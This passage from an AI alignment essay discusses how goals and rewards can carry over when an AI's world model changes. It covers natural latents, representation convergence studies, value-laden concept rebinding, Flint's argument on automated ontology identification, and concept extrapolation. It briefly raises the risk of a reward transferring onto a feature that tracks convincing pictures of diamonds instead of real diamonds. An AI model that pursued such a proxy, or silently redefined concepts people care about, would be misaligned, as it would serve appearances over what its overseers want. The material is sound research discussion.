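A reward defined on a concept that two models share could in principle carry over from one to the other. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when this is guaranteed. They imagine two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants to be sure that her latent variable Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

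Take two parts of the world that both can observe, X₁ and X₂. For example, these could be two well-separated regions of a gas in a sealed container. The result uses three conditions:

- Agreement: Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: a latent variable explains everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, so that they are independent once its value is known. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
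- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out the latent variable, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The temperature of the gas is approximately a natural latent. Either region is enough to estimate it, and given the temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region gives almost no further information about the other.

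The main theorem assumes agreement and that Alice's and Bob's latent variables both satisfy mediation. Alice's variable is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if it is a natural latent. Redundancy is sufficient because X₁ and X₂ both contain the value of Alice's variable, and Bob's variable must contain everything they have in common to explain it. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable. This satisfies mediation, since X₁ gives no further information about X₂ once X₁ is known. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so X₁ must determine her variable, and by the same argument so must X₂.

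The result also holds approximately. In one of their examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips of that coin. The two batches almost always give the same answer. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for a completely unknown yes-or-no answer. The theorem then implies that anyone whose model contains the coin's bias can work out Carol's answer with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

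This theorem is the closest thing to a proof that a goal could survive a change of ontology. It covers even unforeseen changes, as long as the new model explains the relevant observations. But it proves only that a translation exists, and sets no limit on how complicated the translation may be. If Bob's latent variable is a photograph, for example, Alice's concept is a function of it in the sense that a sufficiently good vision system could compute the concept from the photograph. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two reasoners would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

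Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the two parts are independent once that shared value is known. For the delivery robot, let X₁ be whether a package is on the right desk and X₂ whether its addressee has received it. While everyone worked in the office, the two always matched, so "delivered" was a natural latent. Once half the staff work from home, they match only some of the time. Only a constant function of X₁ then always equals a function of X₂, and knowing a constant doesn't make the two independent. The concept is therefore no longer guaranteed to translate, just when the difference between a desk and a person begins to matter.

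Whether a concept qualifies also depends on how many separate traces it leaves. A broken vase leaves fragments that anyone can see from several angles. A perfect theft from the vault leaves no trace in the camera footage, so "the diamond is still there" does not meet the redundancy condition for that footage.

### Do large networks converge on the same representation?

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that natural latents should be common in trained systems. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains what two observations share, which makes it useful to a system with limited capacity. As evidence that concepts converge in practice, they cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), in which Minyoung Huh and colleagues claim that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. On this hypothesis, images and text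 are both projections of the same world, and larger models with more varied training should recover more of that world.

If this is right, an upgrade might change a reward head's inputs very little, or in a way that a simple map could undo. The evidence is mixed. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common measures of similarity are biased towards large networks. Some of these measures compare the overall geometry of two embeddings, and their scores for unrelated embeddings rise with the number of dimensions. Researchers also often report the best match between any two layers, which favours deeper networks because they have more layers to try.

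To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that each image was paired with the wrong text, measured the similarity that arose by chance, and counted only the excess. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between one standard measure of overall geometry and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a different measure, which checks whether inputs have the same nearest neighbours in both networks. As the language models became more capable, the networks increasingly matched on which inputs are close together, but not on how far apart they are.

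A linear reward head depends on exact positions in the embedding, so engineers could not move it from one network to another just because states have the same neighbours in both. They could instead score each new state by the ratings of its nearest labelled neighbours, which requires only that the neighbours match. This would work best for telling broad categories apart. It would be weak at telling a clean carpet from a stained one, because the two are probably close neighbours in both networks.

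Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested world models in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* by training predictors on top of four kinds of frozen image encoder in five simulated control tasks. Three of the encoders, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE, were transformers, and the fourth, ResNet, was an older convolutional design. Predictors built on SigLIP and MAE grew more similar to a DINOv2 predictor as they trained, measured by their nearest neighbours, while those built on ResNet stayed different. Similarity usually fell at the start of training and then often rose again, so the predictors had not simply inherited their similarity from the encoders. With longer training, similarity sometimes rose further and sometimes fell.

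Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, trained only small adapters between them, and measured how often the combined model could plan a successful route.

| First half + second half | Success in PointMaze | Success in Wall |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 + SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP + DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 + MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP + MAE | 88% | 50% |
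| MAE + DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE + SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

The paper attributes the failures in the last two rows to MAE's weaker planning in the Wall task, since an adapter cannot supply information that the first half lacks. This is probably part of the explanation, but an intact MAE model succeeded 56% of the time there, so joining the models also lowered performance considerably. The successes are encouraging, though the adapters had to learn from data and the planner only had to reach a given image. The study did not test moving a learned reward from one model to another.

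Two philosophical papers question what convergence would mean even if it were complete. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but rejects the claim that they converge on reality, since reality is not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the measured alignment may reflect spurious correlations, and that the hypothesis needs a better account of what determines a representation's content. The second criticism matters for rewards because two networks could share a feature that tracks convincing pictures of diamonds, and a reward on that feature would transfer perfectly but still reward the pictures instead of real diamonds.

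### Rebinding can settle questions of value

All these methods look for the correct counterpart of an old concept. Sometimes there are several candidates, and the choice between them depends on what people want. An example from Arbital is whether carbon-14, whose nuclei have eight neutrons, should count towards diamond when the programmers knew only about atoms.

Each method would nevertheless produce an answer, but none of the answers would be based on what the programmers want. De Blanc's criterion would probably translate carbon-14 into the old "carbon atom", because the old model predicts its chemistry correctly. With refitting, the answer would depend on the learning algorithm, because carbon-14 is so rare that the labelled diamonds contain almost none. The theorem about natural latents would cover whatever any piece of the diamond reveals about the whole, which does not include the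 number of neutrons in a particular atom.

The choice does no harm with diamond, but it would matter in Arbital's comparison with chimpanzees. People who agree on every fact about chimpanzees' brains and abilities can still disagree about how much to care about them, and a machine that redefined "person" on its own would take a side. Arbital suggests that a formal method might handle the clear cases, such as ordinary carbon, and identify the borderline ones so that the system can ask about them.

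The blog post *What's a good ontology?* (2015) makes the more general point that an ontology can be good or bad only relative to someone's values. On this view, people divide the world partly according to what they care about, so a translation based purely on prediction may omit the distinctions that matter most to them.

Pärnpuu doubts that one method could handle every case, because he regards ontology identification as a family of problems. In some, the new model describes the same things in more or less detail, as in the corridor. In others, the level of detail stays the same but the context changes. Pointing a finger, for example, is neutral in one culture and insulting in another. A goal may also turn out to refer to nothing, as when someone asks a system to find a sister who doesn't exist, and then no translation between states would be correct.

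### Would an automatic method prove too much?

Alex Flint extends the argument about values in *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a response to Christiano and colleagues' report on the guarded diamond. He supposes that someone has found a fully automatic method and asks what else it could do.

The method learns to answer a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", from examples that people can label perfectly. Flint requires the resulting reporter to be safe and helpful. A safe reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may wrongly answer "no". A helpful reporter correctly answers "yes" in at least one case that people could not label perfectly. Without the second requirement, a reporter could memorise the examples and answer "no" in every other case.

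A method that always meets both requirements can be repeated. Since the reporter's "yes" answers are certain to be correct, the engineers can add them to the labelled examples and run the method again. Each round solves at least one more case. If suitable predictors are available at every step, the process can stop only when it has solved every case.

Flint finds it hard to believe that any method could do this in every case, because people adjust their concepts in unfamiliar situations to suit their goals. At a paragliding event he attended, the organisers distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. A very experienced pilot then arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers could have redrawn the distinction in several reasonable ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes. A method that solved every case would have to anticipate such choices, even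 though its training examples were all plain questions of fact. Flint asks where the method could have got its information about people's values. He hoped to turn this argument into a proof that no such method exists, but says he did not succeed.

Readers on two forums raised several objections. One commenter on the essay's LessWrong copy pointed out that a process can keep making progress without ever reaching a complete solution. Suppose the task is to classify essays, and people have labelled only simple ones below a certain length. In each round, the classifier could learn to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay that exceeds the limit. It would solve new cases every round without ever solving an interesting one. Flint agreed and suggested a much stronger requirement, that each round solve some percentage of the remaining cases.

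Other commenters objected to the requirement of perfect safety. No learner can be completely certain, and errors accumulate when it treats its own guesses as labels. If each round is 99% likely to be correct given that all earlier rounds were, the chance that all 100 rounds are correct is about 37%. A learner whose confidence falls as it moves away from the original examples would avoid the paradox, and Flint accepted this answer. He also agreed that repetition cannot extract more information than the original data contain. For him, the open question is how much of it there is about unfamiliar cases.

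Another objection is that Flint's puzzle about values arises mainly from cases where the question has no clear answer, such as a diamond ground to dust, even though he begins by excluding them. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" in such cases. A system that protects the diamond could then choose only plans whose outcomes are clear, and would never need to decide whether dust counts as a diamond.

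Flint replies that recognising an ambiguous case also requires knowledge of people's values. He imagines a surgical robot that turns someone's dog into its exact mirror image, molecule by molecule. The dog looks healthy, but it can't digest any food and soon starves. Nobody would mind if the robot did the same to a diamond. Moving or rotating either one is harmless. A system with only geometric information could not detect that reflection makes "healthy dog" ambiguous but not "diamond in the vault".

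This is Flint's best argument, but it depends on the narrow data he allows the method. A system that also had data on what people want from their dogs could infer that a dog unable to eat is not healthy in the sense that matters to its owner. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about dogs and their owners. His argument therefore counts against methods that use only structure and factual labels, including de Blanc's, but it is weaker against a system that has learned about human purposes from other data.

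### Proposing several extensions and asking

Concept extrapolation, an approach from the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, gives up on full automation. When the system encounters a situation that a concept's examples don't cover, it works out several ways to extend the concept and asks people which one they meant. The delivery robot would keep both the head that rewards packages on desks and the head that rewards packages received, then look for a situation where the two give very different scores.

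If the old labels leave m independent directions of a linear reward head undetermined, m well-chosen and accurate ratings are enough to determine them. The split variable left one direction undetermined, so one question was enough. The embedding with 4,000 features and 1,000 labels would need at least 3,000 questions, so a practical system would have to ask first about the differences most likely to matter. Choosing those differences also requires some knowledge of what people care about, though far less than answering the questions without asking people.

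Programmers who have never heard of neutrons would need to learn some nuclear physics before they could say whether carbon-14 counts towards the amount of diamond. They would be making that choice for the first time, so the system could not have found their answer in any of the old labels.
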